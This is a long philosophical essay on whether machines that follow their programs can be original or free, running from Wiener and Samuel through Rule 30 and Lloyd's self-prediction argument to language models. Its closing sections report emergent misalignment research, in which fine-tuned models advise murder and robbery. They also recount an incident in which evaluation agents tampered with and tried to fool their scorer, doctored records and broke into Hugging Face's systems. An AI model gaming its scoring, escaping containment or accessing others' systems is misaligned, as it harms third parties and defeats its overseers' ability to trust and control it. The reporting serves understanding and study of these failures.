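Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew a warning from programs like Samuel's in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he concluded that they were no longer under their makers' "completely effective control".

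Wiener did not think these programs broke their rules, and he allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. He feared they would understand it too late, because machines work much faster than people and learning leaves the designer with little grasp of how the machine reaches its conclusions. A machine might also do exactly what its instructions required and still ruin its owner. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, and a military machine, trained on war games, that wins on points even though the nation does not survive.

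Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what has gone in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules.

Samuel's reply combines two claims. The first, that nothing comes out except what went in, is about executing the program, and it is true if "what went in" includes the games the machine has played. The second is about doing what the builder intended, and it doesn't follow from the first. During Samuel's second series of tests, a programming error disabled the procedure by which Beta took over Alpha's formula. The computer executed the faulty program correctly, but the result was not what Samuel intended. The loophole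 he closed in the learning procedure is similar, since a program that learned to count squares would have followed his rules perfectly.

Samuel could answer that such errors belong to the programmer and show no will in the machine. He took roughly this view two decades later, in draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener (Samuel, 1981). He called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid, but endorsed Wiener's earlier judgement that the danger in machines comes from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. He added that this judgement still held even though computers had become more complex, so he evidently did not expect complexity to produce a will. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that machines rebel, but it does not address Wiener's bottle factory, which has no will of its own and bankrupts its owner through a badly chosen instruction.

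Wiener was using the builder's-intention sense, and he was right that a machine can depart from its builder's purpose without departing from its program. But Samuel's program is a weak example of this. Samuel built it to learn to play well, so when it beat him it was doing what he intended. He had not foreseen its moves, but he had chosen its goal, and he could restore earlier coefficients by hand if the learning went wrong. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener granted that the designer had in one sense built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argued that the designer could not have foreseen all its new habits, or he would have beaten it easily. This shows that Samuel lacked foresight, but people often give a task to someone whose moves they cannot foresee, and they hire lawyers partly for that reason. Wiener also reported that Samuel, who was no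 expert, learned to beat the program again after more instruction and practice.

The exchange also counts against premise 4, that the appearance of freedom comes from programming too complex to read. The learning routine that adjusted the coefficients was about 650 instructions long, and the program regularly printed its leading coefficients. Samuel could read all of this and still not know what the program would play next, because he hadn't done the calculations. Turing's explanation of surprise, that people do not see every consequence of what they know, fits this case better than complexity does.

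### The Lovelace test

Turing's standard for originality is fairly easy to meet, since a programmer need only fail to anticipate something interesting. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a harder one in 2001, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. Under their Lovelace test, a machine originates something only if it meets three conditions:

1. The machine produces the thing in question.
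2. It does so by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fluke.
3. Its designer cannot explain how it did so from its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions. Nor can anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources, including plenty of time.

Samuel's program seems to meet Turing's standard but fail this one. After a surprising move, Samuel could have printed the coefficients, followed the lines of play the program had examined and found the score that determined its choice. This would have been tedious, but the test allows for that.

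One objection to the test is that it measures what the makers know. Suppose Ann designs a program that composes a tune, and she can explain how it did so. Ben arrives at an identical program by trial and error and cannot explain the tune, however long he tries. Under the test, only Ben's program counts as having originated the tune, although both programs went through the same steps. If Ann then explained the program to Ben, his program would no longer pass, even though it hadn't changed.

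Bringsjord and his co-authors knew that their test concerns the relation between a machine and what its designer can explain. They could reply that a designer's failure to explain is only a sign of originality, but the test doesn't identify what in the machine it is a sign of. They could try to remove the dependence on Ben by replacing the designer with an ideal investigator, such as McCarthy's Martians, who can follow every electronic step. No ordinary program would then pass, because a complete record of the steps shows how the program produced its output, and the test would just assert premise 1 indirectly. A defender might object that a record of a billion additions doesn't really explain why a tune is good. That may be so, but whether such a detailed record counts as an explanation depends on who needs it.

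A better measure of what learning adds would depend on the machine's history rather than on anyone's knowledge. Samuel wrote the rules, the list of features and the learning procedure, but in the first tests he gave every feature the same weight and let the program adjust the weights. If it had played different opponents, it would probably have ended up with different weights and made different moves, whether or not anyone could explain why. That is a good reason to say that some of the program's skill came from its experience rather than from Samuel, even though his code determined how it used that experience.

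Play against a copy complicates this, because without randomness or human intervention, the code and the starting positions determine every coefficient that Alpha will reach. Its later skill then follows from what Samuel wrote, though he could not have written that skill down himself. Whether that counts as originality depends on whether working out consequences does. People usually credit a mathematician for proving a theorem, even though it follows from axioms she did not invent.

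### The same question about people

Samuel ended the quoted passage by writing that anyone who disagreed with him about machines had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently thought few readers would accept the second option, but it is close to step 6 of the argument. Turing had been more willing to consider it. In 1950 he asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. In the 1951 broadcast he saw two ways to reconcile free will with a machine that behaves like a brain. Either our feeling of free will is an illusion, or we have free will but nobody could tell from our behaviour. He did not know how anyone could decide between them.

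Compatibilists would reject the choice, since they think human action could be mechanical without the will being an illusion. Learning gives their view some support, because it lets an agent change how it weighs reasons in light of what happened when it acted on them. Samuel's program did this in a very limited way. It came to give more weight to the centre, or less to mobility, because its earlier evaluations had turned out badly. Sceptics and libertarians will be less persuaded, because their objections to a programmed agent apply equally to one that learns.

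Wiener thought the program's learning was no different in principle from that of a human player, whose choices are also limited. One large difference in practice is that no number of defeats could have lowered the value Samuel's program assigned to pieces, whereas a person who keeps losing at checkers can decide that winning doesn't matter and quit. A sceptic will suspect that she quit to serve some deeper aim, such as enjoying her evenings, and that she didn't choose that aim any more than the program chose the value it assigned to pieces.

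## Rule 30 and what unpredictability adds

Samuel could print out his program's coefficients whenever he wanted to know why it had made a move. Turing considered someone who sees only a machine's answers. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its answer to an untried number from its earlier replies.

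Turing was answering an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green at once. But a rule of conduct is something a person can consciously follow, and to be a machine, a person only has to be governed by laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Failing to find such laws doesn't show that there are none. If observation always revealed them, somebody watching the Manchester computer should be able to work out its program in a reasonable time, and Turing did not think this was possible even in a thousand years.

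Turing's program supports one part of step 6, that people might follow a program without anyone being able to tell from their behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that they do. It also fits premise 4 badly, because the program was short and anyone who had the instructions could have calculated a reply in advance. The questioner couldn't predict the replies mainly because Turing kept the instructions to himself, rather than because they were complex.

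### A rule that anyone can read

Rule 30 is unpredictable even though nobody hides anything. It is a recipe for colouring rows of squares, or cells, black or white, and the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram made it famous. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and on that cell's two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Write 1 for black and 0 for white. OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. So if the cell above and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the new cell copies the left-hand neighbour, and otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

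```
0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

For example, the middle cell of the third row has three black cells above it. The rule gives 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 1 XOR 1 = 0, so the cell is white.

Some facts about later rows are easy to work out. For example, every row from the third on begins black, black, white. The middle column starts black, black, white, black, black, but nobody knows a formula that gives its millionth cell without working through the rows above. The first n rows of the triangle contain n² cells, so filling in a million rows means colouring a trillion cells. The failure to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists.

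Changing the XOR in Rule 30 to OR makes the pattern easy to predict. A new cell is then black whenever any of the three cells above it is black, so the pattern is a solid triangle whose millionth row has 1,999,999 black cells. The two rules are equally short and deterministic, but only the new one has an obvious shortcut for working out a distant row without computing all the rows before it.

An observer may therefore fail to predict a system because she doesn't have its program, or because she has the program but must run it to see what it does. Turing's questioner faced the first obstacle, and a copy of the instructions would have removed it. Anyone studying Rule 30 faces the second. Rule 30's starting row is known exactly, unlike the starting conditions of the weather, which nobody can measure precisely enough to prevent forecasts from failing. Turing illustrated this measurement problem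 with an electron whose displacement by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Trained neural networks raise a further difficulty, since people can have every number in the program and not know what the numbers do.

### Irreducibility and apparent freedom

A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to run it step by step, or to do some other computation that is just as long. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, contrast this with astronomy, where Kepler's laws predict the orbit of a gas planet quite well without tracking its molecules. An irreducible process allows no such simplification. Strictly, irreducibility applies to a particular question about a process rather than to the whole process, since Rule 30's left edge is easy to predict and its middle column seems not to be.

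Wolfram applied this to people in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He suspected that the brain's parts follow definite laws but that their overall behaviour is an irreducible computation, and he thought this was the origin of the apparent freedom of the human will. Selmer Bringsjord, one of the inventors of the Lovelace test, objected that a will can appear free without being free, and that Wolfram had explained only the appearance.

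Even Wolfram's explanation of why our will appears free is a conjecture. Krumm and Müller point out that he gave examples of irreducibility but no exact definition. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, under which a function f is irreducible if every efficient way of computing f(n) essentially has to compute f(1) through f(n − 1) along the way. For Rule 30, f(n) would be the nth row. It is unclear how many functions meet this definition, and nobody has shown that a human decision does.

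### Lloyd's argument about self-prediction

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2012) defended a similar explanation with a proof in *A Turing Test for Free Will*. He argued that we feel that we have free will because we cannot in general compute our own decisions in advance, even if they are deterministic.

Lloyd imagines a numbered list of all possible deciders, meaning systems that answer yes-or-no questions by a process that a computer could simulate. He numbers the questions too. Each decider has a time limit of T computing steps, and silence at the end counts as a no. (A dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point must fight.) Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to question k. Now suppose that somebody has a method for computing f that is always right and never takes longer than T. She could use it to build a contrary decider, g, which takes each question k, finds out how decider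 number k would answer it, and gives the opposite answer:

g(k) = NOT f(k, k)

If there were only three deciders, with invented answers, g would look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| g | no | yes | no |

The contrary decider reverses the answers in bold, so it disagrees with every decider in the table about at least one question. But the full list is supposed to contain every decider that finishes within the time limit, and g does finish, since reversing an answer takes hardly any time. It must therefore have its own number on the list. Call that number g as well, and ask g about question g:

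g(g) = f(g, g), because f correctly predicts every decider on the list

g(g) = NOT f(g, g), because that is how g works

The two lines cannot both be true, so the fast and infallible method cannot exist, but a slower infallible one does. Its running time may have to grow roughly as the square of T, so predicting deciders with a limit of 1,000 steps might take on the order of a million steps. If deciders have no time limit, no general method exists, because it would have to determine whether any given decider will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

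Lloyd then allows a decider to take a description of any decider, including itself, as part of its input. The same reasoning shows that such a decider can't answer every question about its own decisions within its time limit. The proof works for both deterministic deciders and those that make random guesses.

The result rules out only a method that works for every decider and every question, so a particular decision may still be very easy to predict. For years Lloyd and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew all along what he would order. The time limit is also measured in steps, not seconds, so a faster computer could run through a person's deliberation and announce the decision before the person reached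 it. Lloyd finds this possibility demoralising.

The lunches also count against Lloyd's explanation of the feeling of freedom. He had enough evidence to predict his order in one step from the rule "He always has the chile rellenos," so the limits of computation don't explain why he failed to foresee it. Perhaps someone who is deliberating doesn't treat her own record as settling what she will do. If so, people would feel free even if predicting themselves were easy.

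Lloyd attributes the feeling of freedom to ignorance of outcomes, whereas Spinoza had attributed it to ignorance of causes. Hiccups are a problem for both explanations as stated, because we can be ignorant of their causes and timing without feeling that we chose them. Lloyd excludes them by requiring the system to be a decider that can model itself. His "Turing test" has four criteria: the system makes decisions, it does so by a process that a computer could simulate, it can at least partly model itself and others, and it cannot predict its own decisions. A system that meets all four will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model anything. Lloyd thinks that a phone's operating system comes close to passing, and he even suggests that it seems to meet all the criteria for free will. His proof supports only the claim about belief. As he says at the end,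 compatibilists can take the results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain an illusion.

### Must a predictor copy the agent?

Krumm and Müller agree with Bringsjord that the difficulty of prediction explains only why agents seem free. They look for a property closer to real freedom, and give the example of John, a cook who chooses his breakfast from thousands of dishes. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his brain and his flat, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and have the computer predict what he will eat. Later the scientists open the safe, show him the correct prediction, and tell him that his thoughts that morning had no effect on his choice, because the computer got the same result from the previous night's data.

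John should not care whether the computer finished before or after breakfast, so the speed of prediction, which was central for Lloyd, no longer matters. Krumm and Müller ask instead whether the computer had to represent John's thoughts about his wife to get the answer. John has reason to worry if some unrelated method would have worked as well. But if every successful prediction has to reproduce those thoughts, the scientists have only made another copy of John and let the copy decide. Krumm and Müller say a process has *computational sourcehood* if others can typically reproduce its results only by running a nearly exact simulation of everything relevant in it, however long that takes. They conjecture that many processes have this property.

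The conjecture is hard to prove, partly because it is difficult to say what counts as a copy. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, tried several definitions. The simplest version, that a general-purpose computer must always imitate other programs step by step, is false. If a program calculates an enormous prime number, throws it away and prints nothing, a computer designed to recognise that program can skip the calculation and finish immediately without printing anything.

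They therefore limited the claim to a large and varied set of programs, and asked when one machine's memory contains another machine's state. If any method of reading the state off is allowed, even a clock contains everything. Someone could see from the clock that 500 steps have passed, run John's program for 500 steps and announce that she has found John's state in the clock, although she computed it herself. Requiring the reading to be quick does not exclude this method. Requiring it to be simple excludes too much, because a computer could simulate John faithfully while encrypting every part of him that it was not using at that moment, and no simple method could find the copy. Krumm and Müller present this encryption argument as informal. They concluded that the reading must preserve structure, so that two similar states of John correspond to two similar states of the computer. The 2023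 paper develops this idea, but still without a complete definition.

Sourcehood has one clear advantage over unpredictability, since it depends on what is in the process rather than on how well anybody can calculate. Even so, it can't be enough for freedom. If nobody can produce Rule 30's middle column without in effect producing its rows, Rule 30 is the source of its own pattern in much the same sense as John is the source of his decision about breakfast. John differs from Rule 30 because his process contains thoughts and feelings about his wife, and he acts on them. Krumm and Müller would probably accept this, as they set out to define only one aspect of free agency. An incompatibilist will add that the previous night's data also determined the copy's decision, so the copy raises the same problem as John.

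### From unpredictable to free

Anyone who infers that a system is free because nobody can predict it has to explain why Rule 30 isn't free. Rule 30 has no goals and represents nothing as true, so it isn't an agent. It also never compares the possible colours for a cell before producing it.

A defender might say that Rule 30 lacks freedom because it is deterministic, and that real chance would supply it. The astronomer Arthur Eddington argued in 1928 that quantum physics had removed science's objection to free will, in a book that Turing borrowed from his school library. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes an early, unpublished essay in which Turing wrote that the will can determine the action of atoms in part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies this action. He later dropped the idea. In 1950, he described a computer with a random element, whose instructions could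 include throwing a die and storing the result. He noted that people sometimes described such a machine as having free will, but he would not use the phrase himself.

He did not explain why, but his example of a use for randomness suggests a reason. Suppose a machine has to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It can try 51, then 52 and so on, or it can pick numbers at random. Either way it stops at 81, since 8 + 1 is 9 and 9² is 81. Chance affects which numbers the machine tries and how long it takes, but the machine's test determines which number it accepts. If chance also determined which number it accepted, the machine would be less predictable and would have less control over its answer. As Lloyd observes, people toss coins when they can't make a decision themselves, and the result of the toss then determines what they do.

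Turing also pointed out that an observer usually can't tell whether a machine uses real chance, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π looks the same. Erratic behaviour is therefore no evidence of the freedom libertarians have in mind, which requires the absence of determining causes. This isn't a problem for their view, since they don't claim that anyone could detect that absence.

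List argues that people are often predictable because they choose for reasons that others understand. His friends can foresee that he won't order alcohol, for example, and he takes their success as a sign that the choice came from him. If he started ordering at random, they would be wrong more often, but it's hard to see how he would be freer.

An incompatibilist can reply that List had no real alternative if his brain was deterministic. List answers that a full description of his brain may allow only one next event, while a description at the level of his beliefs and preferences leaves several orders open to him. Both descriptions can be correct, because many different brain states fit the same beliefs and preferences, and those states may lead to different orders.

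Rule 30 shows how this works and where it is vulnerable. If we describe each row only by the colour of its middle cell, the first two rows are black and the third is white. At this coarse level, either colour can follow black, even though the complete row allows only one. Nobody would conclude that Rule 30 could have chosen otherwise. List can reply that such alternatives matter only when the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent choosing between them, and that explaining Rule 30 this way gains nothing. This reply is consistent, but it relies mostly on agency, and openness at a coarse level adds little by itself. It won't satisfy an incompatibilist, who thinks that the full description is the one that counts.

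List's drink orders also raise a problem for computational sourcehood. A waiter could predict List's order from old receipts without knowing why he avoids alcohol, so an accurate prediction doesn't require a copy of List's reasons. But the waiter would get it wrong if List's tastes changed, whereas friends who talk to him could adjust. A method that predicted List correctly in a wide range of circumstances would probably have to represent what he likes and why. Krumm and Müller's proposal is more plausible if it covers only predictors of that kind, and not lucky guesses or guesses from habit.

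### Freedom and the observer

McCarthy's chess example was a reason not to make a program's freedom depend on who is watching. Proudfoot attributes to Turing the view that freedom does depend partly on observers, though only on normal ones. In 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept, meaning that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may see intelligence in a machine where another, who knows the rules of its behaviour, sees none.

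Proudfoot compares this with a common account of colour. Something is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, and it can be red even though none of its particles has a colour. Proudfoot thinks that Turing treated free will similarly, which would give the following definition:

An agent has free will exactly when it seems free to normal observers in the real world, under normal conditions.

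For a learning machine, the normal observer would be a teacher who trains it without knowing its inner workings. Relying on a normal observer makes the view less subjective than it first appears. One eccentric who thinks that his kettle is free would not make it so. Martians and engineers with wiring diagrams are not normal observers, so the machine could still be free even if they could predict its behaviour. Determinism would not rule out freedom either, just as an object can be red even though its particles are colourless.

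Turing probably didn't hold this view. He called intelligence an emotional concept but never said the same of free will, and Proudfoot relies on Turing's remarks about machines that surprise their makers or originate something. Jack Copeland, another Turing scholar, reads him more cautiously, as saying that a deterministic machine could give a convincing imitation of a brain that has free will. Proudfoot objects that Turing was willing to say that a machine had really originated something. However, one of the two possibilities Turing raised in his 1951 broadcast was that we have free will although nobody could tell from our behaviour. That would be impossible if free will depended on how we appear to normal observers, yet Turing said he didn't know how to rule it out.

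As a theory of free will, the proposal also has trouble explaining why surprise and apparent freedom don't always go together. Rule 30's middle column surprises everyone but strikes nobody as free, while List's order surprises none of his friends, who presumably still regard it as his choice. So observers must be responding to something else, such as signs that a system has reasons and acts on them. A compatibilist like List would then ask why those reasons shouldn't be enough to make the agent free, whether or not anyone is watching. The comparison with colour is weakest when observers learn how the system works. A tomato still looks red to someone who has learned about wavelengths, but Turing's second man stopped seeing intelligence once he had learned the machine's rules.

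### Undecidability and agency in recent work

Some recent papers tie agency more closely to the limits of prediction. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that there are always undecidable questions about what a truly autonomous system will do. Such a question is undecidable if no single procedure could answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time.

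Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, acts in ways that outside stimuli do not fully determine, and can sense and change its surroundings. This standard is modest enough that a garden sprinkler seems to meet it if it records which of two flower beds it watered last, checks that the soil is dry and waters the other bed. Yet anyone who knows the sprinkler's design and the weather can predict what it will do for as long as it works.

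To get from this definition to undecidability, Azadi adds the premise that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. He then gives such an agent the goal of imitating a universal computer, one that can run any program. The agent's internal states stand in for the computer's, and its surroundings serve as unlimited memory. Some questions about a universal computer are undecidable, so some questions about the agent are too. But an agent that can achieve any goal can by assumption achieve this one, so the added premise contains most of the conclusion. No person or robot can achieve arbitrary goals or has unlimited space to write in. Azadi also shows that questions about weaker machines, such as those with a fixed and finite memory, are decidable. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that any real agent's behaviour is undecidable, and it doesn't show that undecidability would make a system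 an agent.

Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, argues in the other direction, from a demanding idea of agency to a limit on prediction. A free act in Clech's sense has several possible continuations, and nothing that comes before it forces one of them. The act must also be what first singles out the continuation that occurs. If a predictor in contact with the agent already has the exact answer, the act merely carries out something that was already settled. Clech's argument from there to a computational result needs three more premises:

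1. Adding a device that only reads the situation, and has no causal effect on it, does not change whether the act is free.
2. Any efficient procedure could in principle run on such a device.
3. Completed acts leave short records that anyone can check quickly and that identify what was done.

The first two premises imply that no efficient procedure can correctly identify free acts in advance, because installing one would make the acts unfree, while premise 1 implies that they stay free. Adding the third premise gives a search problem whose answers are quick to check but not quick to find. This would prove that P ≠ NP, which is roughly the claim that such problems exist, and so settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Clech calls the result conditional and does not claim that human decisions satisfy the premises.

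There is reason to be cautious about the premises, because anyone who could establish that people perform acts of this kind, with all three premises true of them, would have proved P ≠ NP by studying human beings. Establishing them must therefore be at least as hard as solving the mathematical problem. Compatibilists also reject the definition of a free act. If List's friends know exactly what he will order and say so at the table, the order fails Clech's test, though it would pass List's own. Clech acknowledges this and says the two accounts have different targets. Clech also assumes an undetermined agent first and derives the unpredictability from that, so unpredictability does not produce freedom in this argument either.

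## Language models and how far their programming can be read

Rule 30 fits on one line, and any reader can see what each part does. The program of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is much harder to read because even its developers can't say what most of its numbers are for. If any machine's programming is too complex to read, as premise 4 says, a language model's should be.

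### What the programming consists of

The part of a language model that people write is short. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. The code specifies how to turn tokens into lists of numbers, what to multiply and add, and in what order. A programmer can write a basic version in a few hundred lines, without including any facts about Texas, rules for rhyming or instructions to be polite.

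Whatever the model has learned about those things is in its weights, the numbers the code multiplies by. Nobody writes the weights. Training starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more likely. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized model that anyone can download, has about 14 billion weights, which would take more than 400 years to read aloud at one a second.

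Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, and with rewards for answers that people or other programs score highly. The data and rewards play no direct part when somebody later uses the model, but they explain the values of its weights, as Samuel's practice games explained his program's coefficients. Developers can also write instructions in ordinary English, called the system prompt, which the code places before whatever the user types.

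In McCarthy's equation, the code is the fixed rule A, the weights and the text so far make up the state, and the user's next message is the signal. The weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation, so a model that seems to learn the user's name only has more text to work from.

### One word at a time

Suppose the text so far is "The robot picked up the". The model keeps a list of numbers for each token (5,120 of them in Qwen2.5-14B) and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which updates them. After the last layer, the code multiplies the final token's list by a fixed table of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies are very large, but three candidate words with invented scores are enough to show what happens next. The code turns the scores into probabilities by a step that programmers call softmax:

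P(word) = e^(score of that word) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

Here e is about 2.718. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11.

| Word | Score | e^(score) | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | below 0.665 |
| pan | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 |
| lid | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.910 and above |

The code then draws a number between 0 and 1 to select a word. This number usually comes from a generator that only imitates chance. A toy generator might multiply its last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. If it starts from 8, it gets 43, which leaves a remainder of 11. Dividing 11 by 16 gives about 0.69, so the robot picks up the pan. Starting from 7 would leave a remainder of 6 and give about 0.38, which selects the cup.

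The starting number is the seed. Running the same model on the same text with seed 8 produces "pan" again, and all the later words repeat too, because the generator always continues from 11 in the same way. The text may still vary in a large commercial service, since rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. Developers can also skip the draw and always take the word with the highest score.

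The draw adds variety, but the model still follows its program in the executing sense. The draw selects "pan" over "cup", but the weights made both likely and "Tuesday" very unlikely.

### Bad code and bad advice

A model can execute all this without error and still do something its trainers neither intended nor expected. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 artificial coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. GPT-4o had rarely written insecure code before, but afterwards it did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's summary of the version that later appeared in *Nature*.

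That was the purpose of the training, but the fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. In one answer, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) quotes another example, in which a user complained that she had had enough of her husband and the model suggested having him killed. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

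The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the figure was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. So the code can't have been the whole cause. What the code implied, perhaps that its author was acting in bad faith, seems to have mattered too. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert asked for comment by Science Media Centre Spain, stressed that training induced this failure and that ordinary models don't behave this way by default.

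The murder advice clearly fits only one sense of "following its programming", which is that the model executed its program. The researchers had not set out to teach the model to give such advice. The advice also doesn't obviously fit the sense of pursuing what training rewarded, since no training example recommended murder. It would fit if the training had reinforced something broader than the examples, such as answering the way a malicious person would.

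In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this by looking inside the model. They first produced the same effect with other bad training data. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after such training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 or so whose activity had risen most and tested each by artificially increasing it. Of the ten that controlled the misalignment best, the most powerful was one they labelled a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and reducing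 it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Sometimes the researchers could tell from this feature that a training procedure was causing misalignment before it showed in the model's answers.

Nadaf looked for a structure of this kind before any bad training took place. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in internal activity between the two runs were very similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this shared pattern during fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

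These results all come from one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so it may have prevented the misalignment partly by preventing the training from working. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the result of Betley's control. Models that Nadaf trained on the "educational" code gave misaligned answers in 4.5 to 8.0% of cases, if anything more than the 1.8 to 5.2% for plain insecure code. Still, a different team, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Part of the explanation for the murder advice was therefore probably in the weights before anyone trained the model on bad code.

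### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fine-tuned GPT-4o only produced text. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models acted on another company's computers in a way their developer had not intended.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to capture a "flag", data proving it had got in. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Nobody asked them to do anything to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

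OpenAI later let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, got into parts of its internal systems and took private data.

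Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have just submitted their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool or tamper with the scorer, and searched Hugging Face's systems for clues to how it worked. METR inferred that the attack was mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

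Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that the same reason was the most common one in the agents' written reasoning. Other agents were looking for solutions to their own tasks, or for computing resources and passwords they could share. Many tried to doctor the records of what they had done, he writes, but their target was nearly always the automatic scorer, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

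In its technical report, OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. The two accounts differ about what the agents hoped to find, but in both, the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI calls the actions unintended and says training had encouraged similar ones. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning during training and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on. The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

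This case resembles the thermostat that learned to switch on the lamp beside its sensor, but on a much larger scale, and the agents were also wrong about what the sensor measured. They executed their programs and defeated OpenAI's purpose, probably by pursuing what training had rewarded. The cause is uncertain because OpenAI was studying past training runs. It could see from the records that cheating increased, but not how much less there would have been without the rewards.

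The incident also shows that the weights are only part of the program. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' coding agents normally have. The agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. A person who somehow understood every weight, but had not seen the system prompt or known that the task was impossible, would still have missed much of the explanation.

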